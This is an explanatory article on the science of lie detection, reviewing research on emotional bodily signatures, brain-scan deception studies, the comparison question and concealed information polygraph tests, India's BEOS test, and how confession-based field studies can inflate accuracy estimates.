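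The examiner can also cause the reaction, since one who already suspects the examinee may ask the accusing question in a more hostile way. Stigma may have a similar effect. In research on stigma, Black Americans taking difficult tests show larger rises in blood pressure when others are likely to hold negative stereotypes about them. The researchers used sensors and rooms much like those of a polygraph examination but did not ask anyone to lie, so stigma is a plausible source of false positives, but the results don't show how many it produces.

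The committee thought basic science gave some reason to expect the polygraph to do better than chance, at least with people who had not learned how to manipulate the test. But it expected little improvement from better sensors or scoring, because the main weakness is in the link between the mental state and the body.

### The search for emotional fingerprints

Sweating alone is ambiguous, but heart rate, sweating, breathing and temperature together might form one pattern for fear and another for guilt. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether emotions have such patterns, which some of them call fingerprints.

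*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of whether each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes. It combined about 200 laboratory studies in which researchers made healthy adults feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, or put them in a neutral condition. The studies gave 739 measurements of how the participants' bodies changed from a resting baseline. Emotion clearly affected the body, since 59.4% of the bodily measures increased on average. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, even when a classification program analyzed all the measures together.

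The same emotion also produced different body signals in different studies. The heart-rate result for anger was 0.86 in a 1990 study by Levenson, Ekman and Friesen but −0.20 in a 1992 study by Palm and Öhman, where 0 means no change from rest. The method of provoking the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation.

Robert Levenson, a psychologist who has studied bodily responses to emotion since the 1980s, defends fingerprints by arguing that many laboratory methods, such as showing people photographs, are too weak to produce the full pattern. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and found strong evidence for fingerprints, but Siegel and colleagues object that her review took the most common response to each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. A 2011 meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench also claimed support for distinct emotions.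 *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) disputed that conclusion. The 2011 analysis had merged all the bodily measures into one, so it could not have found a pattern across them.

The data of Siegel and colleagues also leave room for the supporters' view, because the analysis could easily have missed a real pattern that depended on a rarely recorded signal. Only 6 of the 739 measurements concerned temperature, while 244 concerned heart rate. In the 1990 study, heart rate rose almost equally in anger (0.86) and fear (0.91), but skin temperature rose in anger (0.47) and fell slightly in fear (−0.10), which is what a fingerprint might look like.

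More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes an experiment in which healthy older adults watched short films meant to evoke five emotions. Certain combinations of bodily activity occurred more often during some films than others, as people who believe each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern would expect. But everyone saw the films in the same order, so the researchers could not rule out that tiredness affected the results.

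The evidence on faces is similar. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of adults in several cultures, children and people born blind. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to diagnose the emotion from the face. A scowl often means something other than an emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had moderately consistent and distinctive expressions. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used software to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression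 that distinguish emotional experiences.

These results are compatible if faces carry some information about feelings, but not enough to be sure what a person feels at a given moment. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed a rival theory in which emotions have no fingerprints, co-wrote the 2013 comment, the 2018 meta-analysis and the 2019 review. Much of the evidence against fingerprints therefore comes from one side of the debate, although that does not make it wrong.

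Even if each emotion had its own bodily fingerprint, those fingerprints would not identify lies. A test that detected fear perfectly would flag a truthful suspect who is terrified of prison and miss a liar who felt no fear. Detecting lies this way would require a fingerprint of lying itself, but people can lie while feeling fear, amusement, shame or nothing in particular.

### Why a brain scan does not escape the problem

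The same difficulty applies to brain scans, although they seem more promising because they record the organ that produces the lie. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack explained why in his 2006 paper *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* Researchers would see activity in a brain region that earlier studies had linked to some mental process, and conclude that their own participants were engaged in that process. Poldrack called this reverse inference.

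He measured the strength of this inference using a database of published experiments. Broca's area, a region long associated with language, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there is therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, which would raise a 50% belief that a task involved language to only 69%. The inference is legitimate but weak, and it gets weaker as more kinds of task activate the region. The same problem applies to emotions. The amygdala is involved in fear and the insula in disgust, but according to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, neither region is necessary or sufficient for the experience.

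fMRI studies have found differences in brain activity between lying and telling the truth. In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Kozel and colleagues (2005) had volunteers take either a ring or a watch and then deny in the scanner that they had taken anything. The researchers built a statistical model using data from 30 people and tested it on 31 others, and it correctly identified the object taken in 28 of them (90%). But everyone in the study had taken something, so the test measured only how well the model could distinguish a false denial from a true one by the same person. It did not test whether the model could identify someone who had taken nothing.

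Kozel and colleagues later tested innocent people too, in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (2009). The scans flagged all nine participants who had committed the staged sabotage (100% sensitivity) but cleared only 5 of the 15 who had not (33% specificity). The groups were small, but one would expect this result if the scanner had picked up something that guilty and innocent people share under questioning.

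Mental effort is a likely alternative explanation for a signal attributed to lying. A liar usually has to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and say something else that fits the story. *The Contributions of Prefrontal Cortex and Executive Control to Deception*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues, compared brain activity during lying with activity during other tasks. Many of the regions more active during lies were also active when people held information in memory, suppressed a response or switched between tasks. A truthful suspect also does these things when trying to recall a date, choosing words carefully or resisting the urge to argue, and a liar with a well-practised story may need less of this effort.

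Greene and Paxton (2009) separated effort from lying more directly in *Patterns of Neural Activity Associated with Honest and Dishonest Moral Decisions*. They paid people for correctly predicting coin tosses and, in some rounds, let them report whether they had been right. Some participants reported far more wins than luck could explain. These apparent cheats had extra activity in regions related to self-control both when they claimed wins and when they admitted losses. An examiner who treated that activity as a sign of lying would have mistaken their honest admissions for lies.

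People can also produce the signal on purpose. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Ganis and colleagues tested whether fMRI could show that people were concealing knowledge of a date that mattered to them. It identified every individual correctly until the researchers taught participants to make tiny, hidden movements of a finger or toe when they saw certain irrelevant dates. Accuracy then fell to 33%. The movements made the irrelevant dates meaningful too, which largely removed the difference the test relied on.

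Most fMRI studies of lying subtract the activity recorded during truthful answers from the activity recorded during lies. The difference can be attributed to lying only if the two conditions are otherwise the same, but a lie may also be harder, riskier or more memorable than a truth. Studies that use machine learning still need this assumption. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes the equivalent problem in emotion research, where scientists choose films or music that evoke typical cases of each emotion, train a program to tell the resulting brain or body data apart, and treat the pattern it finds as the emotion's "signature". A program trained on easy truths and difficult lies could tell them apart by detecting difficulty.

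### Can a test work without a theory?

A developer could reply that the cause of a signal doesn't matter if the verdicts are right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The National Research Council accepts the principle and notes that some psychological tests support fairly confident conclusions even though their makers chose the questions only because they worked. That confidence comes from a long record of correct results with people like those who now take the test.

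A group at Johns Hopkins University extracted 10,000 features from the polygraph's signals and used a statistical procedure to select those that best separated liars from truthful people. This method might find a useful combination that no theorist would have thought of. If that combination also worked on new people in the setting where an agency meant to use it, the agency would have a good reason to use it, whatever the reason it worked.

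The agency would lack a reason to trust the program anywhere else. Success in a mock theft shows that a test works on people like the volunteers in similar situations, but not whether it would work after a real crime, in another culture, with vaguer questions or with a different examiner. Researchers can try only some of these variations, and a tested theory would help them predict which ones are likely to matter. It would also help them improve the test and anticipate the tricks people might use against it.

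The loss is greatest in security screening. Nobody has a large collection of recordings from active spies, so no one can build the track record that would make a theory unnecessary. Spies also have strong reasons to look for tricks researchers have not studied. If the program has actually learned to recognise fear, a calm, trained spy will pass and a frightened, loyal clerk will fail. The agency could not have foreseen either error from the program's excellent results with mock thieves.

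## Choose questions that separate lying from other stress

No bodily signal is unique to lying, so polygraph examiners compare a person's reactions to different questions. A nervous person should be nervous throughout, so an unusually large reaction to one question was probably caused by that question. That reaction is evidence of a lie only if a truthful person would not react the same way.

The two main polygraph tests choose their questions very differently. Suppose, for example, that an envelope containing $900 disappears one Friday from a drawer in a dentist's office. The receptionist, who has a key to the drawer, denies taking it.

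### Comparing the accusation with an older misdeed

American police would most likely give her a comparison question test (CQT), whose stages Ben-Shakhar describes in *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)*. The examiner first reads the case file and talks to the investigator, so may suspect the receptionist before meeting her. In a pre-test interview, she gives her account, and she and the examiner agree on the wording of each yes-or-no question.

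In CREST's recorded debate *The Polygraph*, the psychologist Aldert Vrij explains how the examiner gets her to deny some common misdeed, such as ever having taken something that did not belong to her. The examiner lets her believe that admitting it would make her a prime suspect, so she says no and is probably lying. The examiner also tries to convince her that the machine is highly accurate, usually with a rigged demonstration in which it appears to identify a card she has picked. She then answers the whole series of questions three or four times while sensors record her breathing, sweating and blood pressure.

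| Type of question | Example | Expected reaction if she took the money | Expected reaction if she did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "Are you sitting on a chair?" | Small | Small |
| Comparison | "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" | Medium | Large |
| Relevant | "Did you take the envelope from the drawer on Friday?" | Large | Medium |

A thief lies on both of the last two questions but has more to fear from the one about the envelope. An innocent receptionist can answer that one truthfully, so the question about the older misdeed should worry her more.

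The examiner pairs each relevant question with a comparison question and rates the difference between the two reactions from −3 (much larger to the relevant question) to +3 (much larger to the comparison question). Two pairs, three bodily measures and three repetitions give 18 ratings, so the total can range from −54 to +54. Under the usual rule, a total above +5 means "no deception indicated", a total below −5 means "deception indicated", and anything else is inconclusive. If the receptionist gets −1 on eight ratings because she reacts slightly more to the relevant question, +1 on two and 0 on the rest, her total is −6 and the result is "deception indicated".

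### Would an innocent person fear the accusation more?

The CQT works only if innocent people react more to the comparison questions and guilty people react more to the relevant ones. Iacono (2001) doubts both assumptions in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*. Most innocent people understand that the result depends on the question about the crime. The receptionist could lose her job over the envelope, but probably not over something she took as a teenager. A guilty person may have denied the theft so many times that the relevant question no longer provokes a strong reaction, while the comparison question is new.

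Supporters of the test have replied to this. Charles Honts and Mary Perry argued in 1992 that innocent people are sure of their answer to the relevant question but are lying, or at least unsure, when they answer the comparison question. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph testing for sex offenders in Britain, makes a broader argument in the debate with Vrij. He thinks the reaction depends on how much a question stands out to the person (its salience), and he agrees that the test does not measure a "lie response". Events people have experienced, he argues, are more salient than things they are only accused of. If the receptionist is innocent, she may remember stealing a lipstick at fourteen but has no memory of taking the envelope.

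Salience is a better explanation than a special reaction to lying. It also fits the 1967 card test, in which the chosen item stood out whether or not people lied about it. But it does not predict which of the receptionist's reactions will be larger, because her memory of the lipstick makes one question salient and the threat to her job makes the other salient. If examiners use the chart to decide which question mattered more to her, the theory will fit any result. They need a separate measure, such as asking innocent people beforehand which question worries them more.

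Ben-Shakhar points out that, by Honts and Perry's reasoning, the test would also favour dishonest people. If people react to the comparison question because their answer is false, a habitual thief should react strongly to it and look truthful. Someone who has never stolen anything has no reason to react, and is therefore more likely to fail.

Honts and Perry themselves warned that an unethical examiner could make someone fail by dwelling on provocative relevant questions and hurrying through the comparison questions. Ben-Shakhar replied that an honest but suspicious examiner may do the same without noticing. The scoring is more consistent than the questioning. Iacono reports that when examiners who knew nothing about the cases rescored 267 police charts, their agreement with the original scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But rescoring a chart can't correct for how the first examiner asked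 the questions.

Other comparison questions also have problems. The oldest test compared the accusation only with neutral questions. Grubin and Iacono, a critic like Vrij, both reject it because an accusation is likely to arouse innocent people too. In the newer directed lie test, the examiner tells people to lie in answer to the comparison question, for example by denying that they have ever made a mistake. The examiner then knows that this answer is false, but guilty people can more easily see which questions they should react to.

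Vrij thinks the CQT lacks a solid theory. He says Honts now accepts this but considers it unimportant because the test works. The claim that it works depends on accuracy studies in which it is often hard to establish who was lying.

### Hiding the true answer among false ones

In 1959 the psychologist David Lykken proposed a different approach, the concealed information test (CIT), which checks whether a suspect recognises details that only the culprit and the investigators should know. Suppose the police have kept four details secret: the missing envelope was green, it lay under a box of gloves, it held a concert ticket as well as the banknotes, and a hairclip held the banknotes together. The examiner asks the receptionist whether the envelope was blue, yellow, green, pink or grey, then covers the other three details in the same way. The receptionist denies knowing any of the answers.

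If she did not take the envelope and knows nothing about it, green means no more to her than pink. She may be terrified, but her fear should be the same for all five colours. The false answers are therefore a much better control than the question about her past. The thief knows that green is the right answer, so it should produce an orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or significant. Sweating increases, breathing becomes shallower, the heart slows for a few seconds and the pupils widen.

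Researchers have tested this explanation's other predictions. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, reports that the reaction fades with repetition and is stronger when the true detail comes up less often and for details that people later remember better, as the theory predicts. But the heart can stay slow for 15 seconds, while an orienting response should slow it for no more than about five. The effort of holding back a reaction may add to the effect. Ogawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Trends in Research on the Polygraph Tests*, describe a newer version of the theory, response fractionation, in which different mental processes drive different bodily measures.

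Lykken's scoring gives 2 points if the true detail draws the largest reaction of the five, 1 point if it draws the second largest and nothing otherwise. With four questions the maximum is 8. Suppose the examiner decides in advance that 6 or more means recognition. For someone who knows nothing, the true detail is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth in each question, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 equally likely results. These are the ones that reach 6:

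- 8 points: the true detail comes first all four times (1 way).
- 7 points: it comes first three times and second once (4 ways).
- 6 points: it comes first twice and second twice (6 ways), or first three times and third, fourth or fifth once (12 ways).

That makes 23 results out of 625, so an uninformed person has a 3.7% chance of failing. The examiner can reduce this risk by asking more questions. With eight questions and a threshold of 12 points out of 16, it falls to about 0.3%. Nobody can calculate this risk for the CQT, because nobody knows how often an innocent person will react more to the accusation. *What's on your mind?* (2014) presents this control over false accusations as the main advantage of the CIT over lie detection, although lie detection can be used in many more situations.

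The calculation assumes that all five answers seem equally plausible to an innocent person. If the alternatives to green were white, cream, brown and grey, green would stand out for everyone. The calculation also assumes that no details have leaked. If a recognised detail always draws the largest reaction and the results on the other questions are random, the risk rises quickly with each detail an innocent person knows.

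| True details the person recognises | Chance of scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| One | 12.8% |
| Two | 40% |
| Three or four | 100% |

The table applies equally to an innocent receptionist who overheard the police and a thief who grabbed the envelope in the dark. If each recognises two details, each has a 40% chance of failing, and the examiner cannot tell from the score which one is the thief.

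### How well recognition tests work in the laboratory

Lykken's first experiment, which used only skin conductance, identified 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly flagged none of those who had not. A 2003 meta-analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Eitan Elaad covered 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. Skin conductance differed by an average of 1.55 standard deviations between people who knew the relevant details and people who did not, an AUC of about 0.86. For mock crimes, the difference was 2.1 standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.93. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* reports that the same analysis found an average hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 4%.

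Ben-Shakhar is a leading CIT researcher and a critic of the CQT, so he is not a neutral judge between them, but his evidence that the CIT separates recognition from stress is fairly direct. Two experiments varied how stressed people were during the test, a third varied how stressed they were during the mock crime, and none found that stress made the test less accurate. People also reacted more strongly to the true details when they had a reason to avoid detection, as real suspects do. But Faunce reports in *The forensic polygraph* that the accuracy of skin conductance in mock-crime studies has declined over the decades, perhaps because newer studies imitate police interrogations more closely.

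Another way to detect recognition is to measure the P300, a brain wave that follows a rare or meaningful item. In the usual procedure, about 15% of the items shown are true details and about 70% are false alternatives. The rest are "targets" that require a different response and keep the person attentive, as *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)* explains.

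*Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) combined 54 experiments and experimental conditions. The average effect was 1.59 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.87. The effect was 1.95 when the item was personal, such as the participant's own name or birthday, and 1.11 (an AUC of about 0.78) when it came from a mock crime. The mock-crime result is more relevant to police, who are interested in whether suspects know details of a crime. Results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly produce an AUC from 0.59 to 0.98.

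The average is hard to interpret for several reasons. Many of the experiments tested only people who knew the true detail and simulated the uninformed group with random numbers. This assumes that innocent people have no reason of their own to react to the true detail, though experiments with a real uninformed group gave almost the same average (1.61 against 1.56). Knappe and colleagues left out studies with perfect hit rates, which may have lowered the average, and included only journal articles, which may have raised it, since null results are harder to publish.

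*Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) reports one of the strongest individual results. It used memories from participants' real activities instead of a staged crime, and the P300 perfectly separated 12 people who saw items from their own activities from 12 who saw only unrelated items. The P300 may also be better than skin conductance at detecting knowledge of details that a culprit barely noticed. *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth* (Gamer and Berti, 2012) tested 20 people a week after a mock crime. Skin conductance responded more to central details than to peripheral ones, and the P300 depended less on how deeply people had processed a detail.

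Guilty people can try to beat either version with hidden movements like those that defeated the fMRI test. In a 2004 mock-crime experiment, such tricks cut the P300 test's detection rate among 11 guilty participants from 82% to 18%. Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory then designed the complex trial protocol, which separates the moment when the person sees the detail from the decision about the target. In a 2011 experiment with this protocol, the test identified 10 of 12 guilty participants who used no tricks and all 12 who did. Much of the evidence for the protocol comes from Rosenfeld's own laboratory.

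Other researchers want to use the test to find facts that investigators do not know. For *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) asked 81 people, mostly students, to imagine belonging to a terrorist group and to memorise a map of a road. About half the maps showed where the group had planted a bomb. The researchers chose a place few people would expect, to keep the uninformed participants from guessing it. Everyone then watched a dot travel along the road four times while sensors recorded their breathing and skin conductance.

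Among the 79 people with usable data, the informed group sweated more and breathed less as the dot passed the bomb. The AUC was about 0.7 at best, which is probably generous because it comes from the most favourable moments in the recording. Searching the quarter of the road around the point where one person's skin response was largest would find the bomb about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a quarter chosen at random. That could help a search party that has no other information, but it would be poor evidence that any one participant knew where the bomb was.

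In *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, Foucher and Huckauf (2026) tried a version of the test that uses eye movements.

### Why police outside Japan rarely use it

Japan is the only country that uses the concealed information test on a large scale. About 100 examiners there conduct about 5,000 tests a year, according to Osugi (2012), in *Daily application of the Concealed Information Test*. Before the test, examiners show the suspect all the possible answers. They drop any question whose answer the suspect admits to knowing, and often replace a possible answer that worries the suspect for an unrelated reason, such as having just bought a watch like the stolen one.

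In many cases the police lack enough secret details. One estimate is that the FBI could have used the CIT in only 13.1% of its polygraph cases, assuming that a proper test needs at least four questions. Ben-Shakhar finds this hard to reconcile with the Japanese figures and thinks habit explains more of the test's limited use. He cites an estimate that only five of the 20 certified polygraph schools in the United States formally taught it. Japan's 5,000 tests show that police can regularly find suitable details, but not in what share of cases, so the FBI estimate could still be about right for American investigations.

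The number of tests also doesn't show how accurate they are. By 2012, Ben-Shakhar knew of only two published field studies of the test's validity, both from the Israeli police.

| | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Guilty people missed |
|---|---|---|
| First study (skin conductance only) | 2% | 42% |
| Second study (skin conductance and breathing) | 5% | 20% |

The test gave few false alarms, as in the laboratory, but it missed many more guilty people than it did there. The Israeli examiners asked each suspect only roughly two questions, straight after a CQT, when reactions may already have weakened. Japanese police typically use five questions and four bodily measures, so they may do better, but field data are needed to check this. Real culprits may also have forgotten details of the crime. In experiments that delayed the test by one or two weeks, people still reacted to central details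 such as the weapon, but often not to peripheral ones such as a picture on the wall. A suspect who passes may therefore be guilty, especially if the examiner asked about things that a burglar in a hurry would not notice.

### Recognition is not guilt

The bookkeeper who put the money in the green envelope would recognise all four details and score 8 out of 8 without having stolen anything. A failed CIT shows at most that the person knows something about the crime, and investigators still have to find out how they learned it.

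In a few experiments, researchers told innocent participants details of the mock crime. In two of these, the informed innocents reacted just like the guilty when tested immediately. When tested later, they reacted less strongly to the true details, but mainly because they had forgotten more of them. Other researchers tried to detect the act itself by changing the question from "Was he killed with a knife?" to "Did you kill him with a knife?" An innocent person who knows about the knife can truthfully answer no to the second question. In one study the new wording reduced the false positive rate among informed innocents, but only to 50%, and in a later study it made no difference.

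The test can work when people do not lie. In the complex trial protocol, they press the same "seen" button for every item, true or false. Knappe and colleagues include an experiment in which the P300 identified 75% of people who lied about recognising a personal item and 44% of those who told the truth about it. Lying seems to have strengthened the reaction, but many people reacted without lying.

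### Reading "experience" from brain waves in India

Users of the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature test (BEOS), developed in India, make the stronger claim that an EEG can distinguish people who lived through an event from people who merely know about it. In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic and sentenced her and her husband to life in prison. According to Stanford Law School's *Update on Indian BEOS case* (2009), the prosecution relied heavily on a BEOS test as proof that she had "experiential knowledge" of the poisoning.

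Sharma had agreed to the test. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, an investigator read out the prosecution's version of the crime in the first person ("I bought arsenic"), mixed with neutral sentences such as "The sky is blue". Software then looked for signs that she was remembering an experience rather than just understanding a sentence.

The P300 research supports BEOS to the extent that it shows EEG can detect recognition, but people can also recognise things they have only heard about. Indian investigators have used BEOS in more than 1,000 cases, though that doesn't show how often the results were right. A speaker in an interview on ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, knew of no evidence, only the assertion, that the test could distinguish experience from second-hand knowledge. Finding Dulcinea reported an objection from Rosenfeld, who has spent much of his career developing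 P300 tests, that nobody had seriously peer-reviewed or independently replicated the technology. A six-member Indian committee, led by the head of a national institute for mental health and neuroscience, also found that such tests had a "sub-optimal scientific basis" for use in court.

The design described in the Sharma case also lacks the main protection of the CIT, which is a set of equally plausible answers to one question. Anyone accused of poisoning would find "I bought arsenic" more significant than "The sky is blue". Since the accused usually knows the accusation, the examiner can't calculate how often an innocent person would react to it by chance. To support the claim about experience, the makers would have to show that BEOS can separate people who committed an act from people who have only heard a full account of it. CIT experiments with informed innocents made almost that comparison,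 and the test often failed to separate the two groups.

The Bombay High Court later released Sharma and her husband on bail. The Carnegie Council reports that the court found the evidence against her insufficient but did not mention the brain test. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that courts could not use such tests without the suspect's consent, but consent does not make them more accurate. Some defendants now request them. In August 2026, for example, three men accused of involvement in the leak of a medical entrance exam asked a Delhi court for a polygraph and a "brain mapping" examination to demonstrate their good faith, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi court seeks CBI response on accused's plea for lie detector test* (2026). Investigators had already filed charges against 13 people in the case, so a useful recognition test would need details that the accused could not have learned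 from the charges, the press or their own lawyers.

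## Establish who was really lying

Supporters of the CQT answer doubts about its theory by pointing to its accuracy, which nobody can measure without knowing who lied. In 1975 a polygraph examiner told the Minnesota legislature that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". An examiner who was wrong a third of the time might have been able to say the same. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) explains that such a record proves little because police usually turn to the polygraph when they have little other evidence, so the truth may never come out, and they seldom keep investigating once they have a result they trust.

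### Where the truth can come from

In a mock crime, the researchers know who is lying because they assign who commits the crime. They might send a random half of their volunteers to steal money from an office and the other half on a harmless errand, and promise everyone a bonus for passing the polygraph. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the liars also differ from the others in temperament or history.

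But volunteers have little to lose. Iacono argues that innocent volunteers may find a prying comparison question about their past more disturbing than a question about a pretend theft, and so look truthful more easily than real suspects would. Volunteers who commit the theft take the test straight afterwards, before repeated denials have dulled their reactions, and have little reason to learn how to cheat. These differences would make the test look more accurate in the laboratory than it is with real suspects. But higher stakes could also improve the test if they made innocent people worry more about the comparison questions. The National Research Council concluded that the larger effect can't be determined from theory. Only one of the laboratory studies it reviewed, from 1982, had consequences that mattered to the participants' futures, and it was too small to be useful.

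Confessions come from real suspects in real cases and can also clear other suspects, but some are false. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a 2011 report by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues for the American Polygraph Association, describes a laboratory study of 12 people in which one of the six truthful participants confessed. The researchers removed that person and reported perfect accuracy. In a police case, the confession would probably have been treated as proof that the person had lied.

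Polygraph practice may increase the number of false confessions. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) cites Honts's analysis of FBI procedures, which treat inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts estimated that 83% of innocent people who take an FBI polygraph test are then interrogated. If one of them fails the test and then falsely confesses, a field study that treats confessions as proof of guilt will count the polygraph's mistake as a correct result.

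Court verdicts come after both sides could challenge the evidence. However, courts convict some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones, and a verdict isn't independent of the polygraph if the test result influenced the prosecution. Honts and colleagues also cite a 2013 study of people who were later exonerated, in which 62.9% of the polygraph tests taken before their convictions had supported their innocence. A researcher who trusted the verdicts would have counted those correct results as errors. The figure is a poor guide to accuracy, because prosecutors may drop cases against people who pass, and people who failed would then be overrepresented among those convicted.

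Physical evidence can be the most independent way to establish who lied. Matte (2012), in *Critique of Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, describes a 1991 study that checked polygraph results against urine tests and found the polygraph more than 95% accurate. The polygraph chart has no effect on the result of a urine test. But few crimes leave such a clear trace. A fingerprint on a drawer shows that someone touched it, but not that they took the envelope inside. Police who have conclusive evidence also have little need for a polygraph.

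### How a coin flip can look perfect

Most field studies of the CQT rely on confessions. Researchers take charts from police files, keep the cases in which somebody confessed, and ask examiners who know nothing about the cases to rescore the charts. This method has a serious flaw, because the polygraph test affects who confesses.

Suppose a test is no better than a coin flip, and police give it to 100 guilty suspects. Fifty fail, the police interrogate them, and 20 confess. The other 50 pass, so nobody interrogates them or learns that they are guilty. A researcher who collects every case with a confession will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed the test, and report a sensitivity of 100% when it is really 50%. Scoring the charts again would not reveal the problem, since examiners who read the same chart usually agree.

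The same selection can make the test look accurate for innocent people. Innocent suspects have nothing to confess, so researchers usually count them as innocent when another suspect in the case confesses. In 1991 Iacono imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a test that again works like a coin flip. The police test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases and stop testing in a case as soon as a suspect fails. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and nobody else does.

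| What happens | Crimes | Confessions | Tests that enter the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guilty suspect goes first and fails | 200 | 40 | 40 guilty people who failed |
| The guilty suspect goes first and passes, then the innocent one takes the test | 200 | 0 | None |
| The innocent suspect goes first and fails | 200 | 0 | None |
| The innocent suspect goes first and passes, then the guilty one fails | 100 | 20 | 20 guilty people who failed, 20 innocent people who passed |
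| The innocent suspect goes first and passes, then the guilty one passes | 100 | 0 | None |

The police gave 1,200 tests, and half of the results were wrong. The study includes 80 of these tests, all with correct results. It leaves out every innocent person who failed, because the real culprit in their case never confessed.

Honts and Thurber criticise this example in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They argue that police cases rarely involve exactly two suspects, and that the example works only if the polygraph is the sole source of information about guilt and guilty people confess only after a test. They also know of no study in which the CQT did no better than chance. This last objection doesn't answer Iacono's argument, because he used a worthless test to show that this kind of study could not reveal that a test was worthless.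 But the other objections matter, because if some guilty people pass the test and confess anyway, the study will include some of the test's mistakes.

The National Research Council gives an example that allows for this. Its imaginary test catches two-thirds of guilty suspects, and those who fail are three times as likely to confess as those who pass. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail, of whom 60 confess, and 100 pass, of whom 10 confess. The study includes only the 70 who confessed, of whom 60 failed, so it reports a sensitivity of 86% instead of 67%. In general, if the real sensitivity is *s* and failing makes a guilty person *k* times as likely to confess, the reported sensitivity is *ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

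| Real sensitivity | Reported, if failing does not affect confession | Reported, if failing makes confession 3 times as likely | Reported, if failing makes confession 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 67% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 98% |

A reported sensitivity just above 90% could therefore come from a test that catches 80% of liars or from a coin flip. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much a failed test increases the chance of a confession. The field studies the council reviewed generally did not record whether a suspect confessed during the examination or as a result of it.

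Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2003), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimate?*, looked for the bias by comparing guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught in other ways. They found no significant difference in how well the polygraph detected the two groups, which is evidence against a large bias from confessions alone. But investigators may also search harder for evidence against someone who has failed the test, in which case both groups would contain too few guilty people who passed.

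Patrick and Iacono tried to avoid the problem in a 1991 study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They chose cases in which the polygraph had not led to a confession, then searched later police files for confessions that came about in other ways. According to Iacono, the test correctly cleared only 57% of the innocent suspects. The researchers could not estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police had generally stopped investigating once somebody failed. The 57% may also be biased in either direction. Leaving out cases in which the polygraph led straight to a confession probably removed some innocent people it had correctly cleared, and the sample also lacked innocent people who failed so clearly that the police closed the case.

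### What the reviews found

The National Research Council's committee found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy. Its minimum standards included independent evidence of guilt, both guilty and innocent participants, and scorers who did not know who was guilty. Only 57 studies met the standards and gave usable figures, and most of these were still weak. The committee rated them from 1 (best) to 5. Only 18% averaged 2 or better for soundness of design, and only 9% for relevance to real use.

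The 52 sets of laboratory results, from 3,099 examinations, had a median AUC of 0.86, and the middle half fell between 0.81 and 0.91. The seven sets of field results, from 582 tests, had a median of 0.89 but ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. Some of the laboratory studies used the concealed information test, but the median for the CQT alone was similar, at 0.85. The committee concluded that the polygraph does better than chance with people who have not learned to beat it. How much better varied widely between studies. Thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people caught between 43% and 100% of liars.

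An AUC of 0.86 doesn't mean that the test is right 86% of the time. The committee thought that even the range from 0.81 to 0.91 probably overstates accuracy in real investigations. It compared this with medicine, where new diagnostic tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations, which tend to involve clear-cut cases and expert staff.

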